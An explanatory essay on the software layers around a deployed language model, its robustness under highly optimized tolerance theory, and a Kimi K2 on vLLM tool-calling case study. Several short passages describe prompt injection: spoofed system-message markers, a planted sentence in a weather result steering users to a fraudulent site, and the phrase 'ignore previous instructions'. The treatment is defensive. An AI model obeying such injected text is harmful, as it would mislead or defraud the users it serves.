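# How the software around a deployed language model makes it robust or makes it fail

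## The software around a deployed language model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of fixed numbers, called weights, that developers set during training. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are numbered pieces of text such as words, word fragments and punctuation marks, and computes a score for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program repeatedly picks a token using these scores, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. Because the function only computes scores, it cannot fetch a weather forecast, open a file or keep a record of yesterday's conversation. Companies that deploy language models therefore surround them with other software that can do these things.

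The software around a deployed language model forms a stack of layers between the weights and the effects of the model's output. Any layer can be changed by engineers, or can break, while the weights stay the same. In either case, users notice only that "the model" has become better or worse. Researchers also have difficulty separating the model's effects from those of the software. Rombaut (2026) points out in *Inside the Scaffold* that scores on coding benchmarks reflect both the model's ability and the design of the program that runs it, and that earlier studies of agent behavior compared agents that ran on different models. Research on other layered systems offers predictions about where such a stack should tolerate change and where it should break.

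### The layers from the bottom up

*A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides the software into three broad layers: the model, the inference software that runs it, and the application. Tracing a fault requires a finer division.

| Layer | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A sequence of token numbers | A score for every token in the vocabulary |
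| Sampler and serving engine | Requests from users, and the scores | One chosen token after another, up to a stopping point |
| Tokenizer | Text | Token numbers (and, on the way back, text) |
| Chat template | A list of messages and tool definitions | One continuous sequence in the model's own format |
| Output parser | The model's raw output | Separate fields for answers, reasoning and tool calls |
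| Harness | The user's request, the history, the parsed output | The next prompt, a tool call to run, or a final answer |
| Tool interface | A tool's name and arguments | A result or an error |
| Permissions and sandbox | A proposed action | The action, a refusal, or a question to the user |
| Checks on input and output | Messages, tool results, draft answers | The same text, an altered text, or a block |

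The serving engine is the program that loads the weights and answers requests. It converts the scores z into probabilities, usually with the formula p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), and a component called the sampler uses them to draw one token. The temperature T sets how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. When T is near zero, the sampler picks the highest-scoring token almost every time, and raising T makes it pick low-scoring tokens more often. The same weights can therefore give different answers to the same question.

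A serving engine can also enforce an output format through constrained decoding. At each step, the engine identifies the tokens that would break the format, say by leaving out a bracket in JSON (a common text notation for structured data), and sets their probability to the minimum. Zhang and colleagues describe how developers arrived at this technique. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, at first put format instructions in the prompt and parsed the output. This didn't guarantee the right format, so contributors added code to retry and repair bad output, and the code grew from 80 lines to more than a thousand. The core of one constrained-decoding implementation is about 200 lines. The technique guarantees only the form of the output, so a valid tool call can still name the wrong city.

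Most entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary stand for text, but a few, called special tokens, mark structure. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, use a format called harmony. OpenAI's guide to the format lists seven special tokens. For instance, token 200006 opens a message and token 200012 ends a tool call.

Applications usually store a conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool. The chat template is a small program that converts this list into a token sequence in the format the model was trained on, with markers that show where each message starts and what role it has. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models that use different formats even though they were built on the same base model. One format puts a pair of markers around each user message, and the other puts a speaker label before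 every message. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the template omits the marker that opens the assistant's reply, a model may continue writing the user's message.

The output parser splits the model's raw output into fields. A gpt-oss model writes into three channels: one for the final answer, one for its reasoning, and one mainly for tool calls. OpenAI tells developers not to show users the reasoning, because it did not train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the final answers. To hide the reasoning, an application depends on its parser to read a few special tokens correctly.

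The harness, also called a scaffold, runs the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt, queries the model, runs any tool calls in the output, appends the results and queries the model again, until the output contains a message for the user and no further tool call. Harnesses vary widely within this outline. Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they gave the model between 0 and 37 tools. The agents also used seven different strategies for shortening a conversation that is close to exceeding the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once.

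Tools let the model's output have effects outside the conversation. Permissions determine which tool calls run, and a sandbox restricts running code to certain files and network connections. A sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Codex also adds a description of the sandbox to the prompt, which may influence the commands the model produces, but the sandbox itself enforces the limits.

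The outermost checks may be simple rules, a second model that classifies text as acceptable or not, or a person who has to approve an action. They can inspect a user's message before it reaches the model, a tool's result before it is added to the prompt, or the model's answer before anyone reads it.

### One request, step by step

The message format and token numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that on 4 June a user types "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?" into an assistant. An input check finds nothing wrong. The harness then builds a list of two messages. The first has the role "system" and the content "Today is 4 June." The second has the role "user" and contains the question. In a separate field, the harness supplies the definition of one tool, `get_forecast`, which takes a location and a date.

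The chat template and the tokenizer turn all of this into 26 numbers:

```
9001 5120 318 64 2207 13 9009 9005 651 62 8714 25 4067
11 3128 9009 9002 2561 340 6290 287 7019 5439 30 9009 9003
```

Numbers below 9000 stand for text, and the rest mark structure. Token 9001 opens a system message, 9005 opens the list of tools, and 9002 opens a user message. Token 9009 closes whichever of these is open. The seven numbers after 9002 encode the question, including 6290, which is the word "rain". The last number, 9003, opens the assistant's message, which has not been closed, so the most likely continuation is a reply.

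The serving engine runs the weights on this sequence, and the first token that the sampler picks is 9006. In this format it opens a tool call. The tokens that follow spell a short piece of JSON, and a 9009 ends it:

```
{"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"location": "Oslo", "date": "5 June"}}
```

The output only describes a call to the weather service, and other software has to carry it out. The parser finds 9006 at the start, reads everything up to 9009 as JSON and gives the harness a record with a tool name and two arguments. If the output had begun with an ordinary text token, the parser would have treated it as an answer to the user. The harness confirms that the tool exists and that the permissions allow the call. It then queries the weather service, which returns "rain 80%, high 14".

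The harness adds the call and the result to the message list, and the template renders the whole list again. The new sequence starts with the same 26 tokens and continues with the tokens of the tool call. After them come these:

```
9004 6290 4019 4 11 1029 1415 9009 9003
```

Token 9004 opens a tool result, and the final 9003 opens a new assistant message. This time the output contains no 9006 and decodes to "Yes, probably. The chance of rain is 80 per cent, with a high of 14 degrees." The parser labels this an answer, a check on the output passes it, and the harness shows it to the user and ends the loop.

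Real formats follow the same pattern with more rules. OpenAI's guide to its harmony format also uses a weather question as an example. The software that renders the prompt rewrites the tool definitions in a notation resembling the programming language TypeScript and puts them in the same message as the developer's instructions. The model names the tool in a message header, and a parser has to accept the name in either of two places there. After a final answer, the software should generally drop the model's earlier reasoning from the next prompt, but after a tool call it should pass the reasoning back in.

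### Separate fields become one sequence

In the weather request, the harness held the system message, tool definition, question and result in separate fields, but the model received them as a single sequence of numbers. Token 6290 stands for "rain" in both the user's question and the server's result, and only the markers around it indicate where it came from. Training determines how those markers affect the model. In harmony, when instructions conflict, system messages take priority, followed by developer messages, user messages, assistant messages and tool results. The model tends to follow this ranking because it was trained to, which is less reliable than having a program enforce it.

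Prompt injection differs fundamentally from SQL injection, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL is the language of many databases, and for years attackers could type commands into a web form and have the database run them. Parameterised queries solved the problem by sending the command and the data separately, so the database engine can never treat the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from everything before it. An attacker can therefore put text in the data that the model follows as an instruction. David C argues that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection in the way they can rule out SQL injection.

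A more mundane consequence of flattening is that the order of tools matters. To a programmer, a list of available tools usually means the same thing in any order, but reordering it changes the token sequence the model receives. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex failed to list some of its tools in a consistent order. Serving engines reuse earlier calculations when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an old one. The inconsistent order broke that match, so the engine had to repeat heavy computation.

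Part of the sequence may also come from software that the application's developer did not write. For example, the *harmony utils* module in vLLM, an open-source serving engine, assembles system messages for the gpt-oss models. If the developer has defined no custom tools, the module removes one of the three channels from the message's list of valid channels. An update to vLLM could therefore change an application's prompt even if the application's own code stayed the same.

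### How a harness finds and calls tools

A harness needs some way to learn which tools exist. In the early years of tool use, each framework had its own format, and a tool written for one did not work in another, according to the course chapter *Agentic Systems*. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for tool discovery. Anthropic developed it and donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP to the standard connections, such as USB, between a computer and its peripherals.

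Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls an application such as a coding agent a host. The host runs one or more clients, which exchange messages with servers that offer tools. The specification's section on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather service as its example. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, usually a description in plain language, and a schema that formally states the arguments it accepts. The example tool, `get_weather`, requires one argument, a location. To use it, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and "New York" as the location, and the server returns the temperature and conditions as text.

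The harness translates between these messages and the model's input and output. It passes the names, descriptions and schemas from the server through the chat template, and it turns the parsed output back into a `tools/call` request. According to its documentation, the Model Context Protocol covers only the exchange of context and does not specify how applications use the model. Two harnesses can therefore follow the protocol exactly and still give the same model different prompts.

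As of December 2026, the current version of the Model Context Protocol is 2026-07-28, named for its release date. A November post on the project's blog gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version. According to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main change in the current version was to make the protocol stateless. Earlier versions opened a session between client and server. Now every request carries its own version number and capabilities, and any copy of a server can answer it.

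A server that must remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can return an identifier in a tool result, which the model must repeat in its next call. The maintainers report that this works better than hidden session state because the model can carry the identifier from one tool to another. However, the identifier is then kept in the token sequence instead of the network software, so the model can get it wrong. The specification therefore advises servers to answer an unknown identifier with an error that explains the problem.

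### What robustness means

A perturbation is any change in a layer's inputs or surroundings, whether accidental or hostile. Robustness is how well a stated property of a system holds up under a stated set of perturbations. If r(d) is the probability that the property holds under perturbation d, then the worst-case robustness over a set D is the smallest r(d) for any d in D, and the average robustness is the mean of r(d), weighted by how often each perturbation occurs. For example, the property might be that the assistant reports the right chance of rain and the right temperature. Its robustness over the set of common spelling mistakes in city names might be close to 1. If the set also includes a change in the weather service that the assistant cannot handle, the worst-case robustness drops to 0, even though the assistant is the same.

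An anticipated perturbation is one that the designers built, trained or tested the system to handle. For example, the model may write the date in a format that the weather service does not accept. Under MCP, the server then returns an error inside the tool result that explains the fault, and the client should pass it to the model, which can then correct the date. MCP treats a request for a nonexistent tool as an error in the request itself, which a model is less likely to be able to fix.

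All other perturbations are unanticipated. Suppose the weather service switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit and the same forecast arrives as "rain 80%, high 57". The call succeeds, the parser reports no error, and the user reads that Oslo will reach 57 degrees. A schema for the results might not help. In one example in the MCP specification, the schema requires the temperature to be a number, but the unit, Celsius, appears only in the accompanying description. Software that validates the result against this schema would accept either 14 or 57.

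Both of these perturbations are accidents, but others are deliberate attacks, some of which designers can anticipate. A user might type the characters of the marker for a system message, hoping the model will treat what follows as coming from the developer. A tokenizer can guard against this by encoding those characters as ordinary text whenever they appear in a user's message. An attacker with access to the weather service's data could instead add a sentence to the Oslo forecast telling the assistant to send the user to a fraudulent website. The designers may have built a filter for well-known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but David C warns against relying on lists of such phrases because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

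A good record against random errors is weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker can look for gaps in the designers' tests. David C advises putting more effort into conventional software that limits what the system can do. He passes on a simple rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. An assistant whose only tool is `get_forecast` can do little worse than give a false or misleading answer. If the harness also lets the model send email or run shell commands, an instruction hidden in the forecast can make the model misuse those tools.

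## What the theory of layered architectures predicts

A system can pass every test that its designers run and still fail badly after a small change that they did not consider. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed that good design itself produces this combination. Their theory, highly optimized tolerance (HOT), concerns systems that engineers or natural selection have tuned to perform well despite some hazard. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* lists four features of such systems. They are efficient and withstand the uncertainties that the design allows for. They are hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. Their internal structure is specialised and very unlikely to arise at random. Finally, the sizes of their failures follow a power law, meaning that the number of failures larger than some size l is proportional to l raised to a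 fixed negative power. Huge failures are therefore rare, but far more common than a bell curve would suggest.

*Complexity and robustness* (Carlson and Doyle, 2002) calls specialised structure and "robust yet fragile" behaviour the most important features of complexity. It argues that the two reinforce each other and are not accidents of evolution or engineering. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) offers a reason. A system that works only under ideal conditions needs a small fraction of the parts that a robust one needs, so most of the complexity of an advanced system exists to make it robust. A building in a virtual world can have rooms and corridors without insulation or load-bearing walls. Under ideal conditions, the weather assistant from the earlier example could likewise do without input checks, a sandbox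 or error messages. Each of these protects against some kinds of trouble but can itself go wrong.

### Protecting against likely trouble

The theory's standard illustration is a managed forest. Fires start more often in some regions than in others. Firebreaks limit how far a fire spreads, but they take up land that could grow trees. A manager who wants to lose as little timber as possible puts most of the firebreaks where fires usually start. Fires there then do little damage, but a fire in a region with few firebreaks can burn a large area.

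Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, turned this trade-off into an optimisation problem. Event i occurs with probability p_i. Designers spend an amount r_i of some limited resource on it, and each occurrence causes a loss l_i, which shrinks as r_i grows. The designers want to minimise the expected loss, Σ p_i l_i. In a simple case, l_i = 1/r_i and the resources add up to 1. (Doyle and Carlson subtract a constant from this loss, which does not affect the best allocation.) The standard method for a problem with a fixed budget adds the constraint with a multiplier λ and sets the derivative for each r_i to zero:

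```
L = Σ p_i / r_i + λ (Σ r_i − 1)
∂L/∂r_i = −p_i / r_i² + λ = 0
r_i = √p_i / Σ_j √p_j
```

The second line means that p_i / r_i² has the same value for every event, so a little more resource would reduce the expected loss equally wherever the designers added it. Otherwise, they could reduce the loss by moving some of the resource from one event to another. The last line shows that the best share for an event is proportional to the square root of its probability.

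Suppose the weather assistant's developers have a fixed amount of testing time. They expect 90 per cent of disturbances to be misspelt city names and 10 per cent to be changes in the weather service's output. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the best allocation is r = (0.75, 0.25). The expected loss per disturbance is 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6. An even split would give 2.0.

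The advantage depends on how accurate the forecast is. If the proportions turn out reversed, the optimised design loses 0.1/0.75 + 0.9/0.25 = 3.73 on average, while the even split still loses 2.0.

| Actual share of misspellings | Optimised design | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (as forecast) | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% (reversed) | 3.73 | 2.00 |

An attacker makes matters worse by choosing the disturbance. Under the optimised design, every change in the service's output causes a loss of 4, so an attacker would choose that disturbance every time. Under the even split, both kinds of disturbance cause a loss of 2. The even split therefore has the lower worst-case loss, although the optimised design has the lower average loss. Doyle and Csete (2011) note in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior* that a controller with the best average performance against one kind of noise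 can be arbitrarily fragile to other uncertainties. This problem motivated robust control theory, which optimises the worst case.

Misjudging the probability of an event is most dangerous when the event seems very unlikely. If the developers add a third disturbance with an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000, the formula allocates less than 1 per cent of the budget to it. Each occurrence then causes a loss of about 127, which adds only about 0.013 to the expected loss. If the disturbance actually makes up a tenth of all cases, it adds almost 13. Doyle and Carlson likewise conclude that, in general, fitting a design more closely to its assumptions improves its performance but may increase its losses when those assumptions are wrong.

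### Slow flexible layers and fast rigid ones

The resource model divides a budget among separate hazards and leaves out how the parts of a system work together. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) addresses this for control systems such as robots, power grids and the human nervous system. It distinguishes layers, which divide a system by function, from levels, which are the physical components that carry out those functions. In a deployed language model, the harness and the chat template are layers, and the chips and servers that run them belong to levels. The paper uses the word "laws" for limits that no design can escape, the most common of which is a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

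Good architectures ease this trade-off by combining different kinds of parts. Matni and colleagues give the example of a long journey. Planes are fast but land only at airports, while walking is slow but can reach any door. A traveller who walks to a bus stop, takes the bus to the airport, flies, and does the reverse at the other end travels almost as fast as a plane and arrives exactly at the destination. Similarly, in a robot, a slow layer makes complex decisions, a middle layer plans a path, and a fast, simple layer corrects the robot's movements many times a second.

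A mathematical example in the same paper shows how much the combination can gain. It models a system with two control loops, based on how people keep their eyes on a moving target. The system is meant to keep a single number, the error, at zero. At each time step, the previous error carries over, multiplied by a constant a, and new disturbances add to it. The reflex loop corrects unforeseen disturbances of size up to 1, such as a jolt to the head. The planning loop corrects disturbances of size up to δ that are visible in advance.

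Each loop sends commands through a channel with a delay of T steps and a rate of R bits per step. With R bits it can choose among 2^R commands, so a higher rate allows finer corrections. The speed-accuracy trade-off ties the two quantities together: in a nerve of a given size, thick fibres are fast, but thin fibres are more numerous and carry more information. With a = 1 and enough warning of the foreseen disturbance, the smallest worst-case error that any controller can guarantee is

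```
T_L + 1/(2^R_L − 1) + δ/(2^R_H − 1)
```

where L marks the reflex loop and H the planning loop. The first term arises because unforeseen disturbances accumulate for T_L steps before a correction takes effect. The other two terms come from the coarseness of the commands. The planning loop adds no delay term because it can send its commands early.

Suppose each channel's rate equals its delay, with a value of 1 for a fast channel and 4 for a slow one, and let δ be 10. With fast channels for both loops, the error is 1 + 1 + 10 = 12. With slow channels for both, it is 4 + 1/15 + 10/15 = 4.73. With a fast reflex and slow planning, the layered design has an error of 1 + 1 + 10/15 = 2.67, lower than with either uniform design.

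This result depends on the warning. If the large disturbance arrives unannounced, the planning loop's term becomes δ × (T_H + 1/(2^R_H − 1)), and the ranking changes:

| Design | Worst-case error with warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast channels only | 12 | 22 |
| Slow channels only | 4.73 | 44.73 |
| Fast reflex, slow planning | 2.67 | 42.67 |

The layered design goes from best to nearly worst, although none of its parts has changed.

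The anatomy of human nerves fits the model. The optic nerve, which serves planning, has about a million thin fibres, while the nerve that carries balance signals for reflexes has about 20,000 fibres that are more than four times as thick. Matni and colleagues also describe an experiment with a mountain-biking video game. Players steered along a winding trail, held the wheel steady against jolts from a motor, or did both at once. Their errors in the combined task did not differ significantly from the sum of their errors in the separate tasks. This agrees with the model's assumption that the two loops' errors add up, although the correlation between the combined errors and the sums was only 0.57.

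A coding agent divides work in a similar way. The model may take minutes to plan a change to a program, and it can attempt almost any request. The sandbox applies fixed rules to each file access almost instantly, but it cannot judge whether the change is wise. The comparison is loose because the formula concerns numerical errors in a control system, but it suggests asking which problems the designers expect the model to notice in advance, and which layer would catch any it misses.

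### One protocol between many parts

Layers can hide their complexity from each other, a practice called virtualization. A computer has several kinds of memory, some fast and expensive and others slow and cheap. The operating system makes them look to a program like a single memory, nearly as fast as the fastest kind and as large as the cheapest, so the program's author can ignore the hardware. Similarly, a serving engine lets an application send a language model a list of messages without handling tokens or chips. Such simplifications hold only within limits. Matni and colleagues point out that a robot's planning layer can use a simple model of the robot only as long as the control layer can follow the planned path.

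Virtualization works across many products only if they share a protocol. Doyle and Csete describe this structure as an hourglass, with many applications at the top and many kinds of component at the bottom. The narrow waist between them is a small, slowly changing set of rules that they all follow. On the Internet, the waist is the protocols TCP and IP. IP routes packets of data. TCP adjusts the sending rate and uses acknowledgements to detect lost packets and resend them. Web browsers and cables can therefore be upgraded independently of each other.

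Doyle and Csete call such protocols "constraints that deconstrain", a phrase they take from biology. A protocol restricts how parts may connect, and this restriction makes many combinations usable. Their example is a wardrobe with ten types of garment, such as socks and coats, and ten garments of each type. If people must wear one garment of each type in its proper place, they can make 10 billion outfits. Without that rule, there are more than 10^30 possible heaps of clothes, almost none of which would make an outfit.

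The waist is also where the system is most fragile, because a small breach of the rules that join the parts can make the whole fail. Matni and colleagues illustrate this with Lego bricks. Shaving an imperceptibly thin layer of plastic off the studs can stop two bricks from holding together, while the same damage elsewhere does no harm. Doyle and Csete observe that a coat becomes useless if the seam between shoulder and sleeve comes apart, however good the cloth is.

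Outsiders can also use a shared protocol to get into a system. A virus can use its host cell's machinery to make proteins because its genes use the same code as the cell's. In *Universal laws and architectures*, Doyle compares the spread of genes among bacteria with the spread of software among computers. In both cases, most of the useful material comes from others, and harmful material can arrive by the same route. Doyle calls the abuse of such a route hijacking, and an attacker can do it while following the protocol perfectly.

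Conditions can also change after engineers have fixed the waist. According to Doyle and Csete, TCP/IP's designers wanted it to survive physical attacks on hardware in fairly small networks with trusted users. Today's Internet is huge, and its users are less trustworthy than its hardware, which contributes to its security problems.

### Message formats and MCP as shared protocols

MCP resembles the waist of an hourglass because it is a single standard between many harnesses and many tools. Without a common standard, connecting 20 harnesses to 500 tools would take up to 10,000 separate adapters, but with MCP it takes 520 implementations, one for each harness and each tool. MCP also makes the stack open-ended, because an application that uses it can connect to tools its developers have never seen. Alderson and Doyle contrast the Boeing 777, whose builders know every part before assembly, with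 the Internet, which accepts any device that follows its protocols.

MCP differs from TCP/IP in two ways that matter here. It is still changing; for example, it recently moved to a stateless design. It also specifies the form of messages much more strictly than their content, so two products can follow it exactly and still work badly together.

In the chat message format, the list of messages is a waist, because applications can send much the same list to many models. The special tokens below it are not a waist, because they differ between model families. The chat template connects these two layers. It is small and usually hidden, but every request passes through it. A TCP sender retransmits a packet if it receives no acknowledgement, but the chat template has no such safeguard. When it produces the wrong token sequence, the model still returns text, and the application receives no signal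 that the format was wrong.

Plain text is the most widely shared format in the stack. Web pages, emails and tool results can all enter a prompt because a tokenizer can encode any text. This is much of why language models are useful, but it also lets an attacker reach a model just by writing text that ends up in its prompt.

### How far the theory applies to language models

In the essay *The Paradox of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (December 2025), the engineer Maxim Raginsky tries to apply HOT directly to AI, with language central to the attempt. He argues that abstraction hides complexity, which is both its main virtue and its main danger. AI products aim to create an illusion for users, such as talking to a person with intentions, and the same kind of software that creates a helpful illusion can also create a malicious one. Raginsky says developers force models into a highly optimized state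 through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

Raginsky demonstrates a weakness of layers by repeating the word "of" in a sentence and asking whether the reader noticed. Many readers will miss it because they read for meaning and skip over individual words. He concludes that language is both a powerful interface and a target for hijacking, for people as well as for AI systems. The essay contains no experiments. Testing its claim about training would require comparing the same model before and after human feedback, on inputs the training covered and inputs it did not.

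The older evidence for HOT comes from the sizes of fires and computer files. Doyle and Carlson compared their model with 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land and 130,000 web file transfers at Boston University. They derived the power-law exponents from geometry. If firebreaks are a distance d apart, a fire burns an area of about d², while the density of firebreaks, r, is proportional to 1/d. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/r², which leads to a power law with exponent 1/2 for fires. A web document is one-dimensional, so the same reasoning gives an exponent of 1. Both predictions matched the data closely, but Doyle and Carlson admit that nobody had deliberately optimised either the forests or the web as a whole.

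*Re-inventing Willis* reworks the derivation and raises a further objection, that Carlson and Doyle had to assume three power laws to obtain one for the sizes of failures. Even a simplified version needs two. This weakens HOT as an explanation of where power laws come from, but it barely affects the testing-budget example, whose lesson holds under many other loss formulas. As long as extra resources reduce losses with diminishing returns, the best design gives more protection to more likely events and loses more if the forecast is wrong.

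Self-organized criticality is a rival account of large failures, usually illustrated with a sandpile. Grains fall one at a time until the pile reaches a critical slope, after which the next grain may move a few others or start a huge avalanche. Nobody has to design the pile, and large avalanches begin in the same way as small ones. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), the two theories differ mainly in how they explain such large, possibly catastrophic events. In HOT, they result from unusual disturbances that strike where the design offers little protection.

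HOT fits the forest fire data better than the standard self-organized model, which has an exponent of about 0.15, far from the 1/2 that matches the data. Doyle and Carlson acknowledge, however, that the model's creators did not build it to get the exponent right. HOT also seems the better starting point for software around a language model, because this software is made of different, specialised parts rather than similar ones like the grains in a sandpile. Still, many companies add tools and models without a common plan, so some large failures might come from the way these additions interact. If the self-organized account were right, knowing what the designers had planned for would help little in predicting where failures start.

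The application to language models remains an analogy. The resource model assumes that events are independent, but one error in a chat template can affect every request. The theory also has no measure of loss that covers both a wrong temperature and a deleted file. Researchers can nevertheless test the claim about robustness and fragility without power laws. Nayak, Salim and colleagues did so for three mathematical models of cell division in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (2008). They varied the conditions at random and calculated which mechanisms were most sensitive. They found that the fragile mechanisms included targets of drugs in clinical cancer trials. Experiments on language models can follow the same approach by changing one layer at a time and measuring the effect.

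### Four predictions

Each prediction below comes with evidence that would count against it, because calling a system "robust yet fragile" explains little if every failure can be counted as confirming it. Researchers of industrial accidents, including Charles Perrow, Richard Cook, James Reason and Nancy Leveson, reached related conclusions in other ways, so a confirmed prediction would support a family of theories, not only HOT.

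A stack should tolerate large variations that its developers planned for and fail after small breaches of a protocol. If a user rephrases the question about rain in Oslo so that almost every text token changes, the assistant should still answer correctly. Leaving out the single token that opens the assistant's message may make it fail. The property in this test is a correct answer, and the number of changed tokens roughly measures the size of the perturbation.

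More capable models would count against this prediction if they handled missing markers, renamed tools and unfamiliar harnesses as easily as spelling mistakes, without becoming slower, more expensive or easier to attack. Sensitivity to protocol breaches would then be a temporary weakness of early models. A gain that came with a new weakness elsewhere would fit the theory, so researchers have to test for such weaknesses before they count an improvement as evidence against it.

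Faults should also cluster where layers meet. A template and a parser can each follow their own specification but handle a special token differently, and tests of either one alone would not reveal the problem. The theory would lose support if most serious faults lay within individual layers, such as a wrong calculation in the serving engine or a gap in the model's knowledge. A fair count has to allow for the amount of code. If code that connects layers makes up a tenth of a system and contains a tenth of its faults, the faults do not cluster there. Published incidents are a biased sample, since companies choose which ones to describe.

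The theory predicts that parts developers add for efficiency or protection will themselves become sources of failure. Alderson and Doyle call control systems the main source of robust yet fragile behaviour, because the mechanisms that keep a system stable can do great harm when they fail or when someone hijacks them. They describe a spiral in which each new protection introduces weaknesses that require more protection. LangChain's growing body of code for repairing badly formatted output looks like a small example of this spiral.

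The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which Alderson and Doyle recount, shows how little an additional layer may help. Shortly after launch, software kept from the Ariane 4 crashed the main flight computer, although the new rocket did not need that software at that point in its flight. Control switched to the backup computer, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The backup protected against broken hardware but not against a fault in the software that both computers shared.

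Protection can be worthwhile even if the prediction about added parts is correct, as when a sandbox causes one failure and prevents a hundred. It would be evidence against the prediction if systems' caches, filters and permission checks rarely caused serious incidents, while the weights and the basic loop caused most of them. It would also be evidence against it if researchers added such parts one by one and the number of failures fell each time, with no new kind of failure appearing.

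Finally, the theory predicts that attackers will hijack open formats that many parties share. The more applications accept the same kind of message, the more an attacker gains from learning to abuse it. An attack through plain text or a tool description could work against many independently developed products. The same openness lets useful new tools spread quickly, so restricting it should also hinder those tools. It would count against this prediction if attacks succeeded as often and spread as widely against private formats with few users, or if developers found a way to stop hijacking that still let any newcomer connect and did not reduce what the tools could do.

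## Kimi K2 on vLLM: when model and serving engine disagree about the message format

The Chinese company Moonshot AI sells access to its language model Kimi K2 and also lets anyone download the weights, so other companies can run the model on their own servers, often with the open-source engine vLLM. In late 2025 an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and found that most of the model's tool calls had disappeared. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the engineer's account, traces the loss to three small disagreements about the message format. This is directly relevant to the prediction that small breaches of a protocol do great damage.

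The engineer ran Moonshot's own test of about 4,000 requests. On Moonshot's service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all with valid names and arguments. On vLLM version 0.11.0, it made only 248, of which 218 were valid. Almost all the other requests ended normally with text, though many should have produced a tool call. Because 3,997 requests ran to completion both before and after the engineer repaired the faults, a dashboard that counted only failed requests would have shown no difference.

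### The missing start of the assistant's turn

The largest loss came from the end of the prompt. In Kimi K2's format, the assistant's turn begins with a role marker, the word "assistant" and a second marker that comes just before the content. A prompt that asks for a reply has to end with these three items, but vLLM's prompts stopped just short of them:

```
Wrong:  ... (end of user's message)
Right:  ... (end of user's message) (assistant's turn) assistant (content starts)
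```

Without this opening, the model often continued the conversation as plain text and produced no structured reply.

To locate the fault, the engineer ran the chat template separately and sent the finished text to a lower-level part of vLLM that does not apply a template. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights were the same in both tests, so the fault had to be in how vLLM used the template.

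The template adds the assistant's opening only if it receives an option called `add_generation_prompt`. Moonshot's code accepted this option through `**kwargs`, a Python catch-all for options that a function doesn't list by name. vLLM passes on only the options that a function does list by name, so it dropped `add_generation_prompt` without a warning.

This filter was a deliberate security measure. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61620* (2025) describes a flaw that let people who sent requests to a vLLM server exhaust its processor or memory by supplying their own chat template, or options for one. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620*, a malicious template could do this through excessive looping. Red Hat rated the flaw as moderate because an attacker first needs a login or another way to supply templates. The fix came out in version 0.11.0, the version the engineer tested. Until version 0.11.1, attackers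 could still block a server through template options in a different way, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-62426 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

The filter guarded against hostile options, but it caused a failure of its own by also removing a harmless option that every conversation needed. Moonshot fixed the problem by listing the option by name. The engineer also proposed a change to vLLM that would let standard template options through the filter.

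### An empty string that became text

The second fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call. An assistant message that only calls a tool has no text, so its content may be an empty string. vLLM converts such strings to a standard internal form, a list in which each part of the message has a type. Moonshot had written the template for strings. When it received a list, it printed the list's programming notation into the prompt:

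```
Wrong:  (assistant's turn) assistant (content starts) [{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}] (tool calls start) ...
Right:  (assistant's turn) assistant (content starts) (tool calls start) ...
```

In vLLM, both forms meant that the message had no text, but to the model, the wrong form looked as if the assistant had written a fragment of code before its last tool call. Moonshot changed the template to check whether the content is a string or a list and handle each correctly.

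### A parser that discarded valid calls

The third fault was on the output side. Every tool call in Kimi K2's format has an identifier made up of the word "functions", a full stop, the tool's name, a colon and a number. The model sometimes left out the first part:

```
Wrong:  (call starts) search:2 (arguments start) ...
Right:  (call starts) functions.search:2 (arguments start) ...
```

To get the tool's name, vLLM's parser split the identifier at the full stop, took the second piece and removed everything from the colon onwards. This turned `functions.search:2` into `search`. But `search:2` has no full stop, so there was no second piece. The parser raised an error and discarded the entire call, even though the name was easy to recover.

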